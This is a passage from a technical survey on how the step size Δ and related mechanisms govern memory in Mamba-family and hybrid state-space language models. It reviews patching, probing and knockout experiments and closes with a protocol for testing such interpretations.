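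A researcher can change the decay alone by using Δ′ only inside the exponential, or change the write alone by multiplying it by Δ′/Δ. Either change requires the slower implementation, because the fast kernels take a single Δ for both the decay and the write.

### A phone book with the question first

Yarden and colleagues used patching and scaling to study why Mamba-2 models fail to find a number in a phone book. They put the question first, because if it came last, the model would have to store every entry. In each prompt, they named the person twice, told the model to memorise that person's number, listed the entries and then asked for the number. The ten random digits carry about 33 bits of information, and each layer's state holds over a million values, so the state should have enough capacity to store them.

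The test used two versions of each phone book, one unmarked and one with the word "target" before the right entry, which adds at most two tokens. There were 500 phone books at each length, and an answer counted as correct only if all ten digits matched. Accuracy fell with length in both versions, but much less in the marked one. On long phone books, the added word more than doubled the Nvidia model's accuracy.

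The model might have stored the number in both versions and only failed to read it out in the unmarked one. To check, the researchers replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained a linear probe in each layer to identify the target's profession from the hidden state after the model had read later entries. The probes did better on the marked version, and from considerably earlier layers. The hidden state in the unmarked version therefore held less usable information about the target, even before readout.

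The main experiment used 150 entries for the Nvidia model and 400 for Codestral-Mamba. Yarden and colleagues recorded Δ at the ten digits of the target's number in the marked run and inserted these values into every layer of the unmarked run. For the Nvidia model, this meant 71,680 values, one for each head in each layer at each digit. Accuracy rose nearly to the marked level. Inserting the unmarked values into the marked run lowered accuracy to the unmarked level.

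The rise in accuracy is stronger evidence than the drop, because almost any damage to a network can lower its accuracy. A patch that restores a correct ten-digit answer must have supplied something the unmarked run lacked.

They then multiplied Δ by a constant at the same ten digits of the unmarked prompt. Factors above 1 could raise accuracy to nearly perfect, and factors below 1 could lower it to nearly zero. They call this "oracle" scaling because it requires knowing where the answer is, so it shows what the gates can do but is not a practical fix.

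### The relevance signal arrives late

To investigate why the model doesn't produce a larger Δ if that would solve the problem, Yarden and colleagues trained a linear probe in each layer to distinguish the last digit of the target's number from the last digits of other numbers. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random target above a random distractor, which is 0.5 for guessing. With the mark, the probe could identify the target from the token vectors within one or two layers. Without the mark, the score levelled off only after nearly ten layers.

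They repeated the test using only the step sizes of a layer's 128 heads. In both versions, the score began to rise at about the layer where the target could first be read from the token vectors, and it kept rising for roughly ten layers. The step sizes thus lagged several layers behind the vectors that determine them.

In Mamba-2, a head's raw step size is a linear function of the layer's input, so a linear probe on 128 of these values should do somewhat worse than one on all 4,096 dimensions of the token vector. Running the probe on 128 random projections of the vector would show how much of the gap comes from using only 128 values.

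Patching gives more direct evidence about timing. Yarden and colleagues patched Δ in layer 1, then in layers 1 and 2, and so on until they had patched every layer. Accuracy rose gradually across a continuous range of early-to-middle layers. In the earlier part of this range, the token vectors of the unmarked run already identified the target, but the step sizes did not yet reflect it. Patching the whole token vector, which also corrects B and C, produced a similar curve. Yarden and colleagues conclude that poorly set step sizes are the main fault in these layers, and that by the time Δ responds to relevance, many of the layers that should have stored the number have already processed it.

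### What the phone book leaves open

The task is synthetic, and both models are Mamba-2. Yarden and colleagues suspect that Mamba-3 behaves similarly, but the released Mamba-3 models are too small to do the task reliably.

They also do not report changing Δ at other tokens. Scaling Δ at the digits of a wrong entry would be especially informative. If the model then gave the wrong number, that would mean a large Δ makes a number dominate the state regardless of the name in the question. If it still gave the right number, that would mean the model uses the name to choose between strongly written entries. Near-perfect accuracy after scaling Δ at the right entry is compatible with both explanations.

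Nor do the experiments separate writing from decay. Scaling ten consecutive digits strengthens the first digit's write, but it also strengthens the decay that the other nine apply to it. Suppose Δ at each digit rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The first digit's remaining contribution after the tenth is Δ × exp(−9|A|Δ):

| Δ at each digit | Fast head, A = −1 | Slow head, A = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
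| 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.478 |

The same fivefold scaling removes 86 percent of the first digit's contribution in the fast head and makes it almost five times as large in the slow one. The improvement in accuracy therefore suggests that slow heads carry the number. Some of the improvement could also come from erasing earlier entries, and scaling only the write would show how much.

### Δ sets the strength of a write, B its place

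Bhattacharya found that freezing Δ hardly affects which modes carry a layer's output. This doesn't necessarily contradict these results, because each token adds Δ × B × x to the state and the two studies measure different parts of that product.

For example, a head might have two modes and negligible decay, with B = (1, 0) for the target and B = (0.6, 0.8) for each of ten other entries. If every input is 1 and every Δ is 0.1, reading the first mode returns 0.1 from the target and 0.6 from the others combined. Raising the target's Δ to 2 increases its contribution to 2 and leaves the others' at 0.6. The target now supplies most of the readout, although each entry still divides its write between the modes in the same proportions.

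Bhattacharya compared the modes within a channel, which all share one Δ. Retrieval depends on how strongly the model wrote one token compared with the others, and Δ controls that strength. The experiments also differ in scale, since Bhattacharya froze Δ at every token of ordinary passages, while Yarden and colleagues changed it at ten tokens that contained the answer.

The whole-vector patch fits this account. It corrected B and C along with Δ and gave a similar result to correcting Δ alone, so the unmarked run was probably already writing the digits to a usable place, but too weakly. Patching B alone would test this directly.

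### Heads whose Δ responds but hardly matters

A strong response in Δ doesn't always mean that Δ drives the output. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, looked for channels and heads whose raw step size rises at the marker that opens a text. In Mamba-1 130M, switching off the output of these specialist channels raised the loss by 3.76 nats more than switching off equally many random channels. (A nat is the unit of surprisal when the logarithm is natural.)

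In Mamba-2, altering the input-dependent part of Δ in the specialist heads changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Another set of heads with high activations, which shared only 13 of 254 heads with the specialist heads in the 2.7B model, had at least as large an effect.

This doesn't contradict the phone-book result. One of their interventions on Δ removed the input-dependent part but kept the learned bias, so the heads continued to write and forget at a default rate. They also measured the loss at line breaks and in the eight tokens after the opening marker, where there is little old information to lose. Suppressing a head's output removes the D term and the current token's contribution as well as the memory, so its larger effect doesn't measure memory alone.

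Chang, Tsai and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules* that such a mixture can mislead. Mamba-3 learns a weight, λ, that divides each step's writing between the current token and the previous one. When they set λ to 1/2 in one early layer of each of four released models, LAMBADA accuracy fell by 9 to 20 points. This drop could easily be mistaken for evidence that they had damaged the layer's memory.

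They then split the change exactly into its effect on the current token's contribution to its own output and its effect on the contributions of past tokens. In the 443M model, the full reset lowered performance by 18.8 points, the current-token part alone lowered it by 18.9, and the past-token part alone lowered it by 0.3. The past-token part mattered only when they applied it in every layer, which lowered performance by 13 to 15 points across the models.

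Changing Δ can mislead in the same way, because each token's output is computed from the state that token has just updated. In the phone book, a larger Δ therefore also changes the output at each digit, and higher layers write that output to their own states. The phone number may then reach the answer through those layers rather than through the patched one.

Resetting λ shows what a trained model depends on, but not what the design requires, because another model can learn to do without it. A Mamba-3 model trained with λ fixed at 1/2 from the start has a perplexity of 15.76, compared with 15.72 for one that learns λ. In the smaller models that Chang and colleagues trained themselves, heads with a fixed λ compensated by making each token's B and C nearly perpendicular, so that each token's output included little of what that token had just written to the state.

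### A bottleneck traced to one layer's Δ bias

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) claims that the bias added to the step size in layer 20 of Mamba-130M, just before the softplus, restricts the flow of information through the whole model. Removing this bias changed 45 percent of the model's predictions and shifted its output probabilities by a KL divergence of 813, compared with 1.0 for each neighbouring layer.

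They then tried to relieve the bottleneck by steering, which here means multiplying internal values while the model runs. They selected 668 of 768 dimensions in layer 20 as sensitive to Δ, multiplied 435 of them by 5 and another 155 by 2, and left the rest unchanged. They report an average improvement of 8.27 percent across seven models and six benchmarks. In the 130M model, accuracy at finding a hidden item in a text rose from 84 to 92 percent.

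The steering doesn't test the claim about the bias, because it multiplies the layer's activations and leaves the bias and Δ unchanged. It also covers 590 of the 768 dimensions (77 percent), which is broad for a supposedly narrow bottleneck.

Several results are hard to reconcile. Removing layer 20's activations raised accuracy from 63.5 to 77.0 percent, so both removing and amplifying them appear to help. Steering the selected dimensions left accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, at its baseline of 72.5 percent, while steering random ones lowered it to 67.0. Yet the paper elsewhere reports its largest gain, 17.5 percent, on IFEval. Accuracy on the tuning data also did not rise steadily with the scaling factor. It was 47.0 percent without steering, 43.0 with a factor of 1.5, 47.4 with 2, 46.0 with 3 and 48.5 with 5.

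In slides about the work, Sunku Mohan and colleagues report similar bottlenecks 83 to 90 percent of the way through five Mamba models. They equate low entropy with a bottleneck, but the evidence for layer 20 is a peak in entropy.

The large effect of removing the bias may be weak evidence about layer 20 in particular. If the removal changed a bias near its usual starting value to zero, then, ignoring the input's contribution, Δ would rise from between 0.001 and 0.1 to about 0.69. A mode with A = −1 would then lose half its contents at every token, and writes would become 7 to 693 times stronger. Shifting the bias slightly, by the same amount in layers 19, 20 and 21, would better test whether layer 20 is special.

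### Cutting one token's route to another

Endy and colleagues' Mamba Knockout sets hidden attention weights to zero without changing Δ. The blocked token's information stays in the state and can still affect the outputs at other positions. The method is therefore more selective than changing Δ, which alters the state for every later token.

One study used 672 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that every model it tested completed correctly. It blocked the route from the subject ("Beats Music") to the final token in nine consecutive layers at a time, moving this window through the network. In Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, the probability of the right answer dropped notably when the window covered layers somewhat past the middle. GPT-2 showed the same pattern. Narrower windows had smaller effects, which suggests that the fact can travel through several layers.

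They then divided each layer's features into thirds by the decay rate in A. Blocking only the slowest third had nearly the same effect as blocking every feature, while blocking the fastest third did little. This agrees with Airlangga and colleagues, who reduced recall by cutting long-memory channels. Both results have the same weakness, since fast features would have little information left to block. Comparing the slowest third with the middle third would be a stricter test. The prompts are also short, so a feature needs to retain the subject for only a few tokens, and the sorting ignores Δ.

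When Endy and colleagues blocked the final token from passing information to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They do not explain this result, which suggests caution about all such knockouts. They also acknowledge that a knockout puts the model in an unnatural condition, which could itself change the output.

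### A protocol for testing a reading

1. Write down the prediction before running anything. It should name the tokens, the layers and the direction of the effect, with a calculated change in retention. "A larger Δ at the target's digits will raise recall" can fail, while "these layers matter for memory" hardly can.
2. Change Δ at those tokens, using values from a real run if possible. Repeat the test with only the decay changed and with only the write changed, and check whether the effect comes from the token's immediate output or from what later tokens read.
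3. Make the same change at randomly chosen tokens of the same kind, or in random heads. Match the number of tokens or heads, the layers and the size of the change in |A|Δ. Use many random draws, as Jiang and Zhang did with 30 for their main Mamba-2 comparisons, and record which wrong answers the model gives as well as how often it is wrong.
4. Reverse the intervention. Patch in the other direction, or damage the run and restore the original values in only the parts that supposedly matter. After resetting λ in one layer of the 443M Mamba-3 model, Chang and colleagues restored the current-token contribution in 9 of its 32 heads, and the increase in loss fell from 0.52 to 0.007 nats per token.

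## Memory that the step size and the state matrix do not show

Changing Δ in one layer may leave the output unchanged even if the change makes that layer forget a fact, because the short convolution, the other layers and, in some models, attention also carry information forward from earlier tokens. Retention describes only one layer's recurrence, and in newer designs Δ and A no longer fully describe that recurrence.

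### The convolution's buffer

While a model generates text, each Mamba block keeps its last few inputs to the short convolution in a buffer, separate from the hidden state. In one Mamba-2 layer of Nemotron 3 Super, an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, the buffer holds 40,960 numbers and the state holds 1,048,576, according to the reference page *Nemotron 3*. The step size Δ has no effect on the buffer, which keeps each input unchanged for a few tokens and then drops it.

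Because of the convolution, a step that looks like a reset can increase how much of an earlier token the state holds. Suppose, ignoring the SiLU, that a channel's convolution gives a weight of 0.7 to the current token and 0.3 to the one before. A name has the value 1 and Δ = 1, so a mode with A = −1 and B = 1 stores 0.7. The next token has Δ = 5, which reduces the stored 0.7 to 0.005. But that token's input also includes 0.3 of the name, which the layer multiplies by Δ = 5, adding 1.5 to the state. The state now holds about twice as much of the name as before, even though it retained only 0.7 percent of its previous value.

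The convolution spreads each word over its own position and the next three, so a calculation of whether the word is gone should start from the third position after it.

The convolutions in the 40 Mamba-2 layers of Nemotron 3 Super together reach back up to 120 positions, so recall over a shorter gap doesn't prove that any hidden state held the fact. During generation, a researcher can replace the convolution buffer with one from another text while leaving the hidden state alone, or the reverse, and check whether the answer matches the text that supplied the buffer or the one that supplied the state.

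### Storing a fact again in a later layer

A layer's output joins the residual stream at the current position, where every higher layer can write it to its own state. Suppose two layers both have a time constant of 50 tokens, a name appears at token 10, and the question comes at token 210. By then, each layer retains 1.8 percent of what it wrote at token 10. If the lower layer reads the name out at token 110, the higher layer can store it again and still have 13.5 percent of the new write when the question arrives. The new write can be as large as the original, because the weights between the two states can amplify a weak readout. Calculating retention from token 10 misses this second copy.

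Within a position, information only moves up through the layers, so a lower layer can't recover a fact from a higher one unless the model writes that fact in its output. The generated text then becomes new input to every layer.

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found a relay of this kind in Falcon-Mamba 7B, in the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, and in Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate that transformer. They studied MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which the model must answer with a letter. A "gather head" in one layer condenses each option into the line break that ends it. An "aggregate head" in a later layer then compares these summaries from the final position and picks out the right one. (In Mamba-1, the heads are single channels.)

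In Falcon-Mamba, the two stages are in layers 35 and 36 of 64. With the higher layers removed and only four aggregating channels left, the model answered 52 percent of questions correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Bick and colleagues also restricted gather heads to tokens within the same option and aggregate heads to the summaries, and reported no loss of accuracy in any of the three models.

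The interval that matters for the aggregate channel starts at the line break, not at the words of the option. The gather channel only has to retain those words until the option ends. A channel with a very short memory can therefore be essential for long-distance recall, and a search for long-memory channels would miss it.

The relay also makes knock-outs harder to interpret. If knocking out one channel has no effect, other channels may be doing the same job. Removing 30 retrieval heads lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.1 to 38.7 percent in Llama-3.1-8B but only from 60.7 to 58.1 percent in Llamba-8B. Bick and colleagues conclude that Mamba models spread retrieval over many weaker heads. In the smaller Llamba-3B, accuracy fell from 52.5 to 41.2 percent, so the amount of redundancy varies.

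### Hybrid models

Many recent models mix state-space layers with a few attention layers. The white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family built mainly from Mamba-2 layers and mixture-of-experts layers. The mixture-of-experts layers process each position separately, so they carry no information between tokens.

| Model | Layers | Mamba-2 | Mixture of experts | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
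| Nemotron 3 Nano | 52 | 23 | 23 | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 88 | 40 | 40 | 8 |

The counts for Nano come from Nvidia's *Model Overview* and those for Super from the reference page. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) calls the attention layers "global anchors" that let distant tokens interact directly. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the same design to 108 layers and 550 billion parameters. The next family, Nemotron 4, may need a different analysis because Nvidia says it will have a new architecture (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron 4, Its Next Open AI Models*).

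Nemotron 3 Super has eight attention layers and 40 Mamba-2 layers. The attention layers together add 4,096 numbers to their cache for each token, while the Mamba-2 states hold a fixed total of about 41.9 million numbers. The cache is larger than the states after 10,240 tokens. At a million tokens, the longest text the model supports, it is almost 100 times larger.

A fact that is gone from every hidden state may still be in the attention layers' key-value cache. An attention layer can copy it to the current position, where later Mamba layers can store it again. In Nemotron 3 Super, only four Mamba-2 layers come before the first attention layer. The other 36 receive input that may already include information attention retrieved from the cache, so low retention in those layers is weak evidence of what the model can recall.

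Bick and colleagues tested which part does the retrieval in Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with about six Mamba-2 layers for each use of attention. They disabled nine attention heads at the final position and left the Mamba-2 layers unchanged. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3 to 34.9 percent, while accuracy on tests of general knowledge stayed at 70 percent. However, they had picked the nine heads for their importance to MMLU, which makes the effect look more concentrated than if they had chosen the heads independently. When they ranked heads on a separate task of looking up values in a list, disabling ten lowered MMLU accuracy by only 2 points, and disabling 50 lowered it to 37.7 percent.

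In a second experiment, Bick and colleagues trained each layer of a Llamba-8B model separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama. The assembled model scored 33 percent on MMLU. Restoring one of Llama's attention heads raised the score to 44 percent, and restoring a second raised it to 50 percent. Replacing most other layers, even in full, either helped little or lowered the score.

These results show that aggregation in such models depends on attention, but the Mamba layers may still do the gathering. Attention doesn't always help, either. Lahoti and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on texts of 2,000 tokens, with five recurrent layers for each attention layer in the hybrids. On SWDE, a test of extracting information from semi-structured text, the hybrid version of Mamba-3 scored 58.5 percent and the pure version 28.5 percent. But when they hid a number in 4,096 tokens,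 the pure model found it 50.6 percent of the time and the hybrid 9.4 percent. Adding a normalisation layer raised the hybrid's score to 96.0 percent.

A researcher can test whether a hybrid's answer comes from the cache by deleting the fact's keys and values before the question arrives and leaving the hidden states in place. If the model then answers wrongly, this suggests that it relied on the cache, but a correct answer is harder to interpret because the cache entries of later tokens may contain copies of the fact. Some hybrids use sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent tokens, often about 2,000. In these models, the cache can't explain recall from further back unless the fact was copied forward into entries still in the window.

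### Mamba-3

Mamba-3 changes both terms of the update:

```
Mamba-1, Mamba-2:  h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t x_t

Mamba-3:           h_t = exp(Δ_t A_t) R_t h_(t-1)
                         + (1 − λ_t) Δ_t exp(Δ_t A_t) R_t B_(t-1) x_(t-1)
                         + λ_t Δ_t B_t x_t
```

The model computes λ_t, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. R_t rotates pairs of modes by angles that also depend on the token. When λ_t = 1 and there is no rotation, the rule is the same as Mamba-2's, except that A varies.

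The middle term, which writes the previous token a second time, comes from approximating the integral over a token's duration with a weighted average of its values at both ends of the interval. *Mamba-3 Part 2*, a blog post that derives the rule, writes out the first few states. Leaving rotation aside and collecting the terms for token j gives its coefficient in any later state:

```
retention from j to t × [ λ_j Δ_j + (1 − λ_(j+1)) Δ_(j+1) ]
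```

The size of a token's write therefore depends on the next token's step size. Take A = −1 and λ = 0.5, with Δ = 0.1 at a name and Δ = 2 at the token after it. The old formula gives a coefficient of 0.135 × 0.1 = 0.014. The correct coefficient is 0.135 × (0.05 + 1) = 0.142, about ten times as much. In Mamba-2, a large Δ just after a token would nearly erase it, but here it also strongly writes the token a second time.

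Rotation causes a different error. Suppose a token writes (1, 0) to a pair of modes, the pair turns by 9 degrees per token, and |A|Δ is 0.01. A later token reads only the first mode.

| Tokens later | Readout by the old formula | Actual readout |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.819 | −0.819 |
| 40 | 0.670 | 0.670 |

After 10 tokens, nothing is lost beyond the 10 percent decay, and a token that reads the second mode recovers the rest.

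The model can also store information in the angle alone. For example, it can track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones by rotating a stored vector 180 degrees at every 1 and leaving it unchanged at every 0. The tokens add nothing to the state, so their retention and hidden attention weights are meaningless, even though the state depends on every token. Lahoti and colleagues found that Mamba-3 solves this task perfectly, while Mamba-2 and a Mamba-3 without rotation do no better than guessing.

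The Mamba-3 code rotates B and C by the angle accumulated since the start of the text, rather than rotating the state, and then runs an ordinary decaying recurrence. The output is the same, but a saved state is only compatible with the rotated B and C. The same fact written at two positions can also be stored along different directions in the state, so a probe trained at one position may fail at another.

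Mamba-3 is simpler to read in one respect, because it has no short convolution. Adding one to a 440M model slightly raised perplexity, from 15.72 to 15.85. The second write partly replaces the convolution, but it happens inside the recurrence, so the formula above accounts for it.

### Gated delta-rule layers

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, start from a weakness in Mamba-2: to forget one item, a head must let everything else decay too. Their layer, Gated DeltaNet, can erase by content. With the key written as B and the value as x, the two rules for one channel are

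```
Mamba-2:         h_t = α_t h_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t x_t
Gated DeltaNet:  h_t = α_t [ h_(t-1) − β_t B_t (B_t · h_(t-1)) ] + β_t B_t x_t
```

where α_t = exp(Δ_t A) in both. The dot product looks up what the channel already holds at the address B_t, which always has length 1. The layer removes a fraction β_t of that and writes the new value in its place. Since β_t now sets the strength of the write, a large Δ no longer means that the layer writes the current token strongly.

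Suppose a channel holds the value 5 at the address (1, 0), and the next token has α = 0.99 and β = 1. The table shows how much of the 5 remains when a later token reads that address, excluding the new value.

| Address of the next token | By the decay factor alone | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the same | 4.95 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8), overlapping | 4.95 | 3.17 |
| (0, 1), unrelated | 4.95 | 4.95 |

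If the next token writes a 3 to the same address, Gated DeltaNet returns 3, while Mamba-2 with a write factor of 1 would return 7.95 because it adds the 3 to what is left of the old value.

Calculating how much of a write remains requires multiplying the matrices α(I − βBBᵀ) for all the tokens between the write and the read, in order, so a running sum of Δ isn't enough. The product of the α values is still an upper limit on retention. If it is close to zero, the write is gone, but later tokens may have erased the write even if the product is close to 1.

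Yang and colleagues compared how well 1.3-billion-parameter models find an item hidden in 4,000 tokens. DeltaNet uses the same rule without decay, so its α is always 1.

| | Passkey in repetitive filler | Number in essays |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 99.0% | 18.6% |
| Mamba-2 | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.4% | 92.2% |

Judged by decay alone, DeltaNet should retain everything in both tests, but it fails the second. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the state filling up with essay text, which the layer can't clear quickly. Gated DeltaNet also puts short convolutions before its keys, values and queries, so the convolution problem remains.

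### What to record for each design

| Design | What Δ and A show | What else to record | Tests by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | Exact retention of each mode in one layer | B, C, the output gate, the convolution's inputs and the residual stream | Airlangga and colleagues erased long-memory channels, and recall of early items fell |
| Mamba-2 | Exact retention of each head in one layer | The same as for Mamba-1 | Yarden and colleagues patched and scaled Δ, and retrieval accuracy followed |
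| Mamba-3 | The remaining length of a stored vector, if A is recorded at every token | λ, the rotation angles, B, C and the residual stream | Chang and colleagues changed λ, which tests the second write and not the decay |
| Gated DeltaNet | An upper limit on retention | β, all keys and queries, the convolution's inputs and the residual stream | Yang and colleagues compared whole models, which doesn't test a reading of Δ |
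| Hybrid | Retention in the recurrent layers only | Attention weights and the cache, plus everything the recurrent layers need | Bick and colleagues disabled attention heads and left the Mamba-2 layers unchanged |
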